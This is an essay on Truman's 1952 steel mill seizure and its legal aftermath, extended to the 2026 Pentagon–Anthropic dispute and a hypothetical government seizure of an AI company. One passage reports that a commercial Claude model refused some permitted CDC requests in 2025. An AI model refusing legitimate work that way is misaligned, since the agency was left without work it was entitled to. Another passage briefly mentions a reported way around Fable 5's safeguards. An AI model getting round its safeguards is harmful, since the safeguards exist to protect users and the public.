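The steelworkers had last gotten a raise in December 1950, and most of their contracts expired at the end of 1951. That November they asked for a raise of 15 cents an hour, plus a half cent for each step up in job grade. They also wanted the union shop, a rule that every worker must join the union. The companies made no counteroffer on wages. Benjamin Fairless, the president of U.S. Steel, said a voluntary agreement was unlikely because wages now involved broad questions of public policy. Officials would not promise the companies a price increase beyond the Capehart amount to offset a raise, according to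 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1953).

On December 22 Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union repeatedly postponed its strike while the board worked. On March 20, 1952, the board's public and labor members outvoted its industry members and recommended a raise of 12.5 cents an hour, backdated to January and growing to 17.5 cents by January 1953. They also recommended benefits worth at least 8.5 cents an hour, including six paid holidays, and endorsed the union shop. The union accepted the package, which was worth about 26 cents an hour. The companies rejected it and said they would need to charge another $12 a ton for steel to pay for it.

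### What the raise would cost

In a speech on April 8, Truman said the companies were making $19.50 on each ton of steel and that the board's terms would cost them $4 or $5 a ton (Truman Library, 1952). The table uses $4.50.

| Dollars per ton | With the Capehart increase only | With the $12 increase |
|---|---|---|
| Current profit | 19.50 | 19.50 |
| Price increase | +3.00 | +12.00 |
| Cost of the board's terms | −4.50 | −4.50 |
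| New profit | 18.00 | 27.00 |

The industry's profits had averaged a little over $11 a ton in the three years before the war, so by Truman's figures it could pay the whole raise and still do very well. The companies objected that he was counting profits before tax. They also put the added cost at more than $1 billion a year, roughly twice what his estimate implies for an industry making a little over 100 million tons. But economists at the Office of Price Stabilization had concluded in an internal memo that the companies could absorb as much as 40 cents an hour without raising prices. Their agency was responsible for holding prices down, which may have inclined them toward a high estimate, but 40 cents was well above the board's 26 cents.

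Truman's mobilization director, Charles E. Wilson, sided with the companies. Wilson called the board's recommendations a "serious threat" to the economy and believed Truman had approved a larger price increase. Truman answered that he had relied on Wilson's description of the terms and had changed his mind after studying them. Wilson resigned at the end of March.

In early April, five months after the union opened the contract, the companies made their first wage offer, a raise of 9 cents an hour plus benefits worth a little over 5 cents, without the union shop. The price administrator, Ellis Arnall, reportedly offered them a price increase of $4.50 a ton in private, and they asked for at least $5.50. The union would not take less than the board's full package. On April 4 it gave notice of a strike beginning just after midnight on April 9.

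### Truman's choices on April 8

A price increase would probably have gotten the companies to settle fastest. Truman refused because price officials had already denied increases to makers of paper, brass, trucks and auto parts whose profits could cover their higher costs. He said that if the steel companies could get an exception by risking a shutdown, he did not see how the government could keep controls on anyone else.

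Truman could also have sought an 80-day injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act, but Korman writes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a primer on the case, that he and his staff never seriously considered doing so. In his speech Truman objected that he would first have to appoint a board of inquiry, and that the mills would be shut for a week or two before it reported. The argument was weak, because he had known the strike date for more than two weeks and could have appointed the board in March.

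His argument about fairness was stronger. The union had already postponed its strike for 99 days, longer than the law could have required. An injunction would have kept its members working at their 1950 wages and given the companies no reason to settle. The injunction might also have failed, since coal miners had defied one in 1950.

Another law, the Selective Service Act, let the government seize a plant that failed to fill a military order. But the government did not buy steel directly from the mills, and the act did not mention strikes. Truman also decided not to ask Congress for a new law before the deadline, because he thought Congress would act too slowly.

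Seizure could keep the mills open and put pressure on the companies. Korman draws on the historian Maeva Marcus, who wrote a 1977 book on the dispute, for the view that Truman hoped the threat of a government-imposed raise would make the companies settle quickly without a large price increase. The companies had reason to take the threat seriously, since coal owners were still paying for the welfare fund the government had conceded in 1946.

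Truman had no law to rely on, but he did not think he needed one. He told his staff that the president had the power to "keep the country from going to hell". Chief Justice Fred Vinson, a friend, had advised him privately that the Supreme Court would probably uphold a seizure.

### Eight weeks under Sawyer

Truman put Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, in charge of the mills. Sawyer telegraphed the companies that night and told their presidents to stay on as "operating managers". The presidents had to keep separate accounts for the period of government control and fly the American flag over the mills. Under the seizure order, part of which America's Best History reprints, the companies could go on paying dividends and bond interest unless Sawyer directed otherwise. The union called off the strike.

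This was a token seizure, unlike the Army's takeover of Montgomery Ward in December 1944. Sawyer changed neither the management nor the workers' pay. He waited while the companies and the union held talks, which ran from April 9 to 15 and failed. He then announced that he would negotiate with the union himself and asked the stabilization agency to recommend new wages. Officials also offered the companies a price increase of about $3 a ton, to which the companies were already entitled under the Capehart Amendment. By the end of April, the steelworkers had worked nominally for the government for three weeks without a raise.

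### The campaign against the seizure

Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, replied to Truman in a national broadcast on April 9. He accused Truman of tyranny and of repaying a political debt to Philip Murray, the union's president. The companies followed with full-page newspaper advertisements and tens of thousands of pamphlets. According to Korman, who again relies on Marcus, the companies wanted the public to think about presidential power instead of the dispute over wages and prices.

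Nearly every major newspaper condemned the seizure, and several compared Truman to a dictator. Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge made matters worse while defending the seizure in court on April 24 and 25. He argued that judges could not restrain the president, and that only elections and impeachment limited his power in an emergency. When the judge suggested that this was an argument from expediency, Baldridge called it "expediency backed by power". Truman had to disown the argument.

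The companies' lawyers had gone to a judge's house within half an hour of Truman's speech. One judge refused to intervene, but on April 29 another, David Pine, ruled the seizure illegal, and the workers walked out at once. An appeals court restored government control the next day, and the strike ended on May 2 after Truman asked Murray to call it off.

On May 3 Truman brought the two sides to the White House and warned that he would order a raise if they did not agree. They soon agreed in principle, but during a break to consult their colleagues they learned that the Supreme Court would hear the case and had forbidden any change in wages until it ruled. When the talks resumed, the companies refused to concede anything. This is the best evidence that Truman's threat had worked, since the companies had been ready to settle while he could still impose a raise. They may also have thought that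 the Court's decision to step in made a victory more likely.

On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that no law authorized the seizure, and that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to settle a labor dispute at home, which was a job for Congress. In a separate opinion that later judges have quoted more often, Justice Robert Jackson took a less rigid view, reasoning that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest position because Congress had provided other procedures. Vinson, in dissent, argued that Congress had approved treaties and military spending that depended on steel,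 so the president had a duty to keep the mills running.

### The 53-day strike

Truman ordered the mills returned that day, and the workers walked out. *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952* (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953) counts 560,000 strikers. The strike accounted for about two-fifths of the working time lost to American strikes that year.

A week later the companies offered a raise that they valued at 16 cents an hour and the union valued at 13.3 cents. The companies said the union shop was the only remaining obstacle. Murray denied this and listed other disputes, including seniority and the companies' power to set incentive pay.

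On June 10 Truman asked Congress for a seizure law that would guarantee fair compensation to workers as well as owners. In a speech published by the Truman Library (1952), he argued that both sides would be pushed to settle because they would be uncertain what they would receive. The Senate rejected the proposal by 47 votes to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act, which he refused to do.

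The companies' unity was under strain by then. Some smaller steelmakers signed contracts, and Murray said he had reached terms with Bethlehem Steel in June before the industry repudiated them. In July the companies nearly settled, believing that John Steelman, Truman's acting mobilization director, had promised them $5.20 a ton. Steelman then withdrew the promise, according to TIME's *THE ADMINISTRATION*, and Arnall told one company it could have no more than the $2.84 already due.

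The administration was also preparing a second seizure. In June it had begun ordering steel directly from the mills, which removed one obstacle to using the Selective Service Act. By mid-July newspapers were reporting that Truman might seize part of the industry under that law. On July 24 he called Murray and Fairless to the White House, and they settled that afternoon.

| | Wage board, March 20 | Companies, early April | Companies, June 9 | Settlement, July 24 |
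|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise per hour | 12.5 cents, growing to 17.5 | 9 cents | 16 cents (13.3 by the union's count) | 16 cents |
| Backdated to | January 1 | March 1 | April 1 | March 1 |
| Added benefits per hour | 8.5 to 12.5 cents | Just over 5 cents | Much the same as in April | Just over 5 cents |
| Union shop | Yes | No | No | Compromise |

Under the compromise, new employees had to apply to join the union but could withdraw between their 15th and 30th days at work. Existing workers who were not members did not have to apply.

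The workers won an increase of about 21 cents an hour, 7 cents more than the companies had offered in April and 5 cents less than the board had recommended. Korman puts their lost wages at $400 million, or about $700 each. At 2,000 hours a year, the extra 7 cents an hour comes to $140, so they would have needed five years to earn back those wages. The companies had already offered most of the improvement on June 9, so the last six weeks of the strike gained the workers little more than the compromise on union membership.

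The companies got an extra $5.20 a ton for ordinary carbon steel and an average of $5.65 for all types. The average was less than half the $12 they had asked for, but almost twice the $2.84 Capehart amount that Arnall had said was the limit. Truman's estimate of the cost of the board's package implies about 17 hours of labor per ton, so a raise of 21 cents an hour would cost about $3.60 a ton. The average price increase exceeded the Capehart amount by $2.81, so by this rough calculation customers paid for more than three-quarters of the raise.

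### Did weapons production suffer?

Truman had warned in April that the country had no stockpile of the kinds of steel it needed for defense, and that a shutdown would force it to stop making shells for soldiers in Korea. The short shutdowns that spring gave little support to this claim. They reduced steel output by 2.5 million tons, yet TIME's *STEEL* reported afterward that some types were hard to sell and that dealers were cutting prices.

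The long strike did much more damage. By mid-June, factories making tanks, military trucks, bazooka rockets and mortar shells had closed or reduced shifts. In the strike's sixth week, according to TIME, the mobilization office said the lost output had canceled nearly all the gain from expanding the steel industry since the war began. In July the steel shortage closed the Army's largest shell factory, and the secretary of defense said the defense program was "grinding to a halt". Korman, citing a biography of Truman, puts the total loss at 21 million tons of steel and reports that weapons production fell by a third.

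The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022), by contrast, says that steel made before the strike was enough to meet demand until the mills reopened. That cannot be true of the whole economy, since a steel shortage closed the shell factory and layoffs in other industries exceeded a million by Korman's figures. It may be true of many civilian customers. TIME's *State of Business the Next Five Months* found that the strike had used up excess stocks of appliances and other goods.

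Whether the strike left soldiers short of ammunition is much less clear. General James Van Fleet, who commanded the Eighth Army in Korea, said his troops had run short in the summer and early fall of 1952, and Truman later cited this in his memoirs. But Van Fleet also told Congress that he had been short throughout his 22 months in command. *Steel for Bodies* (Lane 2003), an Army officer's study of the problem, records that General Omar Bradley told senators in January 1952, five months before the strike, about shortages at the front. Army officials later blamed slow production, growing needs and an early belief that the war would be brief. The strike probably made an existing shortage worse.

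The strike's serious effects took about two weeks to appear, and the worst took longer. The country could therefore have withstood the week or two that Truman said the Taft-Hartley procedure would take. But a two-month strike would have harmed the defense program, which is what he was trying to prevent when he seized the mills in April.

### Overreach, price pressure or failed controls

Many of Truman's critics saw the seizure as a grab for power. He had passed over a law written for such strikes, and the government's lawyer had claimed almost unlimited authority for him. But in a message to Congress on April 9, published by the Truman Library (1952), he invited it to choose another course, and it took no action before the Court ruled. Comparisons with dictators therefore look silly, though Congress's silence did not give him a power he lacked. The seizure was also a tactical mistake, because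 it let the companies argue about the Constitution instead of steel prices, where their case was much weaker.

Truman saw himself as resisting companies that were using a war to get higher prices. The evidence partly supports him. The companies made no wage offer for five months, and they eventually settled for less than half the price increase they had said they needed. The union had accepted the board's terms. Still, the companies could reasonably complain that the board had recommended a costly raise without any responsibility for prices, while another agency insisted on a price limit based on costs from before the raise.

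Failed stabilization policy seems to best explain why the strike happened and lasted so long. Fairless had warned in November that the two sides could not settle wages without knowing what the government would do about prices. Wilson thought he had an answer in March and resigned when he found he did not. In July the companies neared a settlement when they expected a price increase of $5.20 a ton, drew back when Steelman withdrew it, and signed when the government granted it. An offer of that size in April might have prevented the strike, though the union shop would still have been in dispute.

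Officials had a good reason to keep prices out of wage talks, since a union and an employer can easily agree on a raise that customers will pay for. But this policy brought on the strike, and officials dropped it to end the strike. Congress put much of the blame on the wage board. When it renewed price controls that summer, it replaced the board with one that had no power to recommend settlements in labor disputes.

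## Emergency powers since 1952 and the dispute over AI companies

In 1953, the year after the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's steel seizure, Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire. Since then presidents have directed industry mainly through priority orders, loans and purchases, although some older laws would still let them seize a plant or a communications network. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, then tried to exclude the company from government business instead. The government has not seized Anthropic or any other AI company.

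### What is left of the Defense Production Act

The original act had seven parts, called titles. Congress renewed only three of them in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. It dropped the other four, which covered requisition, wage and price controls, labor disputes and consumer credit.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president impose priority orders for services as well as goods, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A company that willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Under the 1916 law on compulsory orders, it could have lost its factory. Title III lets the government help pay for new production. Title VII contains supporting rules, including one that protects a company from liability if a priority order makes it break another contract.

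Presidents have used these powers for more than weapons. Trump and Biden used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic. Biden later used it for clean energy, and Trump has used it in his second term to increase mineral and energy production. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that a law meant for wartime mobilization now lets presidents of both parties subsidize favored industries.

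Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. When it lapsed in October and November 2025, agencies could not award new priority contracts, though existing ones continued, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress then extended the act to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A House bill would renew it for five more years.

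On October 8, eight days after the deadline, the administration announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Officials evidently believed they could still spend money under the act, but the announcement does not show that Congress had renewed it or that the administration could still place new priority orders.

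### Seizure laws that survive

Several laws that allow seizure do not need regular renewal.

| Law | When it applies | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 transportation clause | In wartime | Take over transportation systems |
| 1916 factory clause | In war, or when war is imminent | Place compulsory orders and take over a plant that refuses them |
| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | When national security requires prompt delivery, even in peacetime | Place compulsory orders for military or atomic energy supplies and take over a plant that fails to fill them |
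| Communications Act of 1934, section 706, on radio | In war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency | Close radio stations, or have the government use or control them |
| The same section, on wires | In war or a threat of war | Close wire networks, or have the government use or control them |

The Selective Service clause, which Truman's officials considered using against the steel mills in July 1952, covers "articles or materials". It would be easier to apply to a shell factory than to an AI company, because AI companies mostly sell a service. Title I of the Defense Production Act covers services as well as materials, but it is no longer backed by a power to seize companies.

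Section 706 combines the radio law of 1912 with a power over wire communications that Congress added in 1942. Its compensation terms are the same as those of the 1918 telephone takeover. The government could use the section to disrupt an AI company by closing the networks that connect the company to its customers. It is much less clear that the section would let the government take over the company's data centers or models.

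### The Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all of the company's restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

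Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also said that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

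The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans. The department already had the models, so it mainly wanted Anthropic to change the terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

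The Navy had put similar pressure on radio manufacturers during the First World War, when officials hinted that they might take over the plants of companies that objected to its terms. A law allowed such seizures at the time, whereas Hegseth was threatening a priority order, which would have left Anthropic under its own management.

A priority order might not have given him what he wanted. It moves a customer to the front of the line, but Anthropic had not been making the military wait. The Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that the two bans were regular terms, since its commercial customers accepted more restrictions than the military did. The government could have answered that a supplier's views on warfare are not a term of sale, or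 Commerce could have overruled the objection. The administration never placed the order, so no judge had to decide the question.

### The blacklisting

Amodei refused on February 26, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

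Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, using two procurement laws. The older one covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On March 5 the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to the military, while the designation implied that it was a danger. The department's own conduct makes the claim of danger hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close here". In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a powerful new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

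Governments usually seize a plant to get its output, whereas the designation was meant to stop the department from using Anthropic's products. The nearest wartime parallel is the 1944 threat to cut off the Philadelphia transit company's supply of workers unless it stopped discriminating against Black employees. But that company had defied a federal committee's order, while Anthropic had only refused a change to its contract.

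Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Like the owners of the gold mines closed in 1942, Anthropic kept its property, so it would have a much weaker claim to compensation than the owner of a seized plant.

Hegseth also said in his announcement that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. These statements came closest to a requisition, but neither man named a law that would compel the company to keep working, and Amodei had already offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

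### The June orders

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that in June Trump signed a memorandum requiring AI suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on. The requirement resembles a British rule that, from 1915, made munitions companies get a minister's approval before changing wages, though British control went much further.

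On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to turn the models off for every customer to comply. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the method and said it exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

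The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports. The government had kept two of the country's most capable models off the market for more than two weeks without taking possession of anything. The Navy's closure of American Marconi's Siasconset station in 1914 was similar, except that Marconi knew which rules it had to accept to reopen, while Anthropic, by its own account, had to guess what was wrong.

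### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on March 9 because the two procurement laws provide for different kinds of review. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchases during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

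At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might invent new restrictions. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department could simply stop buying from a supplier it did not trust (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing the government, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the older procurement law's definition of a risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Its lawyers had also backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a secret way into its deployed models. Lin blocked Trump's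 government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company, but said the department was free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 the Washington appeals court ruled two to one for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that Congress was concerned with hostile states and sabotage rather than a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

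The government's practical concern has some basis. Anthropic cannot turn Claude off in the department's systems, but a model can refuse a request because of how its maker trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

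But this concern is a reason to test a model carefully or buy a different one. The department and its cloud providers already tested each new version of Claude before using it. The concern is a much weaker reason to tell contractors to avoid Anthropic in work unrelated to the military, and Lin's ruling seems right on that point.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored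 the executive branch.

The Supreme Court ruled for the steel companies in eight weeks, and they got their mills back the same day. Anthropic cannot expect to recover as fully even if it wins. In September the Pentagon's technology chief said the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of the month.

### Talk of government stakes

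In June, Trump talked about the government taking stakes in the leading AI companies, which would be a different kind of control. By November, a stake in Anthropic was still hypothetical. The main recent precedent is the government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel, which it acquired by converting federal grants into shares. It took no seat on Intel's board.

A stake of that size would not have settled the February dispute, because a small shareholder cannot make a company accept "all lawful uses". When the government took shares in enemy-owned companies during the Second World War, it usually held a majority and could replace the directors. In 1919 it owned no part of RCA but had a representative at its board meetings, who could not stop the company from refusing to sell vacuum tubes to its competitors.

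## How far the precedents fit an AI company

No government has seized a frontier AI company, but the Army's procedure for seizing factories in 1944 was consistent enough to apply to a hypothetical case. The president made a finding, an officer took possession and gave notice, the old managers usually kept working, and the Army left soon after output recovered. At an AI company, these steps would give the government firm control over the existing model but much weaker control over the next one.

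### A seizure, step by step

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco employs 4,000 people. It owns a data center in Texas and rents the rest of its computing power from two cloud providers, one of which sells competing models. The weights of its newest model take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The company has refused to retrain the model for a military use, and the president decides to take it over.

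The president would need a new law to seize an AI company whose employees are all at work. The act behind Roosevelt's 1944 seizures applied to labor disputes that interrupted production, and it expired in 1947. Congress could pass a law that lets the president act when a company withholds AI that the armed forces need.

When an officer arrived with military police one evening in 1942 to seize the S. A. Woods shell plant in Boston, guards at the gates could secure it because nobody could carry off its machinery unnoticed. At an AI company, someone could copy the model's weights over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour, and the officer might never find out because the original would still be in place. In 1944, the Army began seizures by giving public notice. An officer seizing an AI company would have to cut off employees' access before giving notice, and he could hardly do that without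 help from the company's own security engineers.

He might also inherit poor defenses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. At that level a company can probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. In an August 1944 order, Roosevelt let the Army protect workers' "families and homes" as well as the plants, presumably because strikers might threaten people who went back to work. The homes of an AI company's employees might need protection too, because a laptop there could have access to the weights.

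By the next morning, the officer's position would look like this.

| | What he would hold | What could still get away |
|---|---|---|
| Texas data center | The building, its chips and its power supply | Almost nothing |
| Rented computing | The company's rights under its leases | The machines, if a cloud provider ended a lease |
| Model weights | Every copy he could find | Earlier copies, and copies on other companies' machines |
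| Staff | The payroll and personnel files | Anyone who resigned, along with what they knew |
| Customer contracts | The right to bill for service | Customers, as soon as they could switch |

An AI company's customers can switch quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026, less than four months after its clash with Anthropic, the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. Private customers would have another reason to leave if the government ran the company that handled their data.

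The officer would then ask the managers to carry on, but they are the people who refused the president. The officer could instead bring in a rival AI company to run the business, as the Army brought in the Murray Company at Woods. The rival could probably keep the current model working but would have more trouble developing the next one. According to jhallard, a competitor would know at once how to use seized chips, but methods designed around another company's model are harder to adopt, and much of the most valuable knowledge is unwritten.

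The 1943 act punished people who organized a strike in a seized plant but not those who merely stopped working. Losing 1 percent of its workers would barely affect a coal mine, but if 40 of an AI company's 4,000 employees resigned, they might include most of the people who knew how to train the next model.

The Army's 60-day rule for returning a plant would not set a return date for this company. The 60 days start when production is restored, and this company never stopped producing, so they would either begin at once or never begin.

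If the government wanted only the existing model, it could requisition a copy of the weights and leave the company alone. The Defense Department already had working copies of Claude when it threatened Anthropic. Seizing the whole company makes sense mainly if officials want to decide what it builds next, but that work depends on employees who are free to leave.

### Steering and stopping

Governments seized coal mines, railroads and steel mills to keep them running, but they may want an AI company to build something different or to stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to be able to halt frontier AI development worldwide. They consider it unacceptably dangerous for the US government to race to build advanced AI itself through a national project.

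The Navy's control of radio in 1917 is the closest precedent, because the Navy both ran the stations it needed and shut down the rest, including the amateurs' stations. The steel seizure of 1952 is much better known but fits badly, because Truman did not want to change what the mills made.

Anyone who used a forbidden transmitter risked revealing its location to the Navy, but a copied AI model can run on a private server without anyone noticing. Training a new frontier model is much harder to hide. Belfield points out that it requires huge, visible data centers and chips from a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. A government could therefore stop the next model far more reliably than it could recall one that had already spread.

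A government can also stop a company's work without seizing the company, as the closing of the gold mines in 1942 and the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

### Staff and the pace of change

The coal miners of 1943 were powerful because there were half a million of them. An AI company depends on a much smaller group of people who can easily find other jobs. jhallard notes that researchers in California can move between companies at will, and that many of the most important ones are already rich. Lockwood (2024) says in *A critique of the call for public AI* that it is misguided to believe governments could recruit and keep such people just by paying more.

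Power Jets, the British jet engine company, is the best match. Its staff grew in the first year of public ownership, and Whittle and his leading engineers left only after ministers stopped them from developing complete engines. AI researchers might likewise tolerate a government owner but leave over what it asked or forbade them to build.

Technical change would make a seized AI model lose value faster than the locomotives McAdoo took over in 1917, which were still pulling trains when the government returned them in 1920. By jhallard's estimate, such a model would fall behind the best commercial models within three months, and within a year it might be behind what skilled hobbyists could run at home.

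Combat aircraft in the First World War are a closer comparison to AI than locomotives are. The Army kept changing its plans for them, and every change wasted drawings, tools and training. Officials who directed an AI company would face similar choices about which model to train, with less time to correct a mistake. The Army did better in the 1940s, when it left design to the companies.

### Money and rented machines

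The famous railroad takeover is also the best precedent on investment. The railroads needed government loans, and McAdoo could not plan large improvements to a system he might soon have to return. An AI company has to order chips and electricity years ahead, so a temporary government manager would have the same difficulty.

People disagree about whether government control would scare investors away or replace them. jhallard expects the threat of seizure alone to lower an AI company's value and make it harder to raise money for computing it has already agreed to buy. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, considers companies that investors have already abandoned. He concedes that they may never be profitable but argues that their products do a lot of good. The railroads of 1917 partly support Schneier's view, because their owners were short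 of money and welcomed a guaranteed income.

The formula for that guarantee would not work, though. Suppose the San Francisco company had operating losses of $2 billion, $4 billion and $3 billion in the three years before its seizure. The standard return was an average of past operating income, which here is minus $3 billion, so the company would get no rent, even if investors had valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars. A court would have to value the company's expected future profits. The British government avoided that problem at Short Brothers by paying the stock market price.

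An officer who took over an AI company would not become the owner of machines it rented, so the government would also have to deal with whoever owned them. In the Second World War the government was often the landlord itself, as at Brewster's new plant in Pennsylvania. An AI company may rent its machines from a competitor. PitchBook (2026) reports that Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX's xAI division under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, and estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have also been arranging a deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

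A case from the First World War fits this problem better than any factory seizure. When the government requisitioned a power company's electricity, the International Paper Company lost the water it leased from the same canal, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay the paper company too. Similarly, officials could order a cloud provider to keep serving a seized AI company, but the government might then owe money to other customers who lost service as a result.

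Cloud providers also have their own interests. Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June restrictions. The Cairo Review suggests that such companies may become a kind of regulator.

Writers on AI often cite the Atomic Energy Commission, which took charge of the American bomb program in 1946. OODA Loop uses it as a warning against nationalization. But the commission is a poor precedent for seizing a private company, because it took over plants that the government had paid for.

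### When the emergency would end

The armistice, the Japanese surrender and a signed union contract all gave governments a reason to hand businesses back. If officials seize an AI company because its technology is dangerous, there may be no similar event to prompt its return, since later models would probably be more dangerous.

Canada's uranium company, Eldorado, is the closest precedent for an AI company. Uranium was just as important after the war as during it, and the company stayed publicly owned for decades. At the S. A. Woods plants, the problem was that the Army could not leave without putting a defiant owner back in charge. Both problems could arise at the same AI company. Klaassen finds that the U.S. government has no exit strategy for its recent shareholdings either, so they don't offer a better model for getting out.

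### Fragile companies and gradual control

jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, argues that forcing control on such a company would destroy what made it worth having. In an imagined escalation, the government makes Anthropic retrain a model to remove its refusals. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the reorganization slows everyone else. Investors lose confidence, and the government rescues the company in return for board seats. By the end it controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

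The scenario's argument about staff is persuasive, but it uses the wrong precedent. It contrasts AI companies with steelmakers, but the 1952 steel seizure left the old managers in charge and did not test anyone's loyalty. Power Jets would have been a better precedent, as would Air Associates, where production suffered under new managers. Power Jets' staff stayed as long as they liked the work, however, which suggests a limit to the argument.

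The best objection, from jhallard, is that AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and a company run by 15 executives would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers. This has become less speculative. Hammond writes in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that current models can work in large teams for weeks at a time. If models come to do most of the research, an officer who secures the weights and the computers will also secure most of the workforce, which no officer could do in 1944. A thief who copied the weights would get the same workforce.

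Others expect the government to tighten its control by degrees, a process they call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review describes three stages. The government first requires reports and tests, then makes companies ask permission for some training and releases, and finally directs part of their work through classified projects and priority access to chips. Outright takeover would come only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. Four things could bring it closer:

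- a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology
- a major advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on the models
- a Chinese breakthrough

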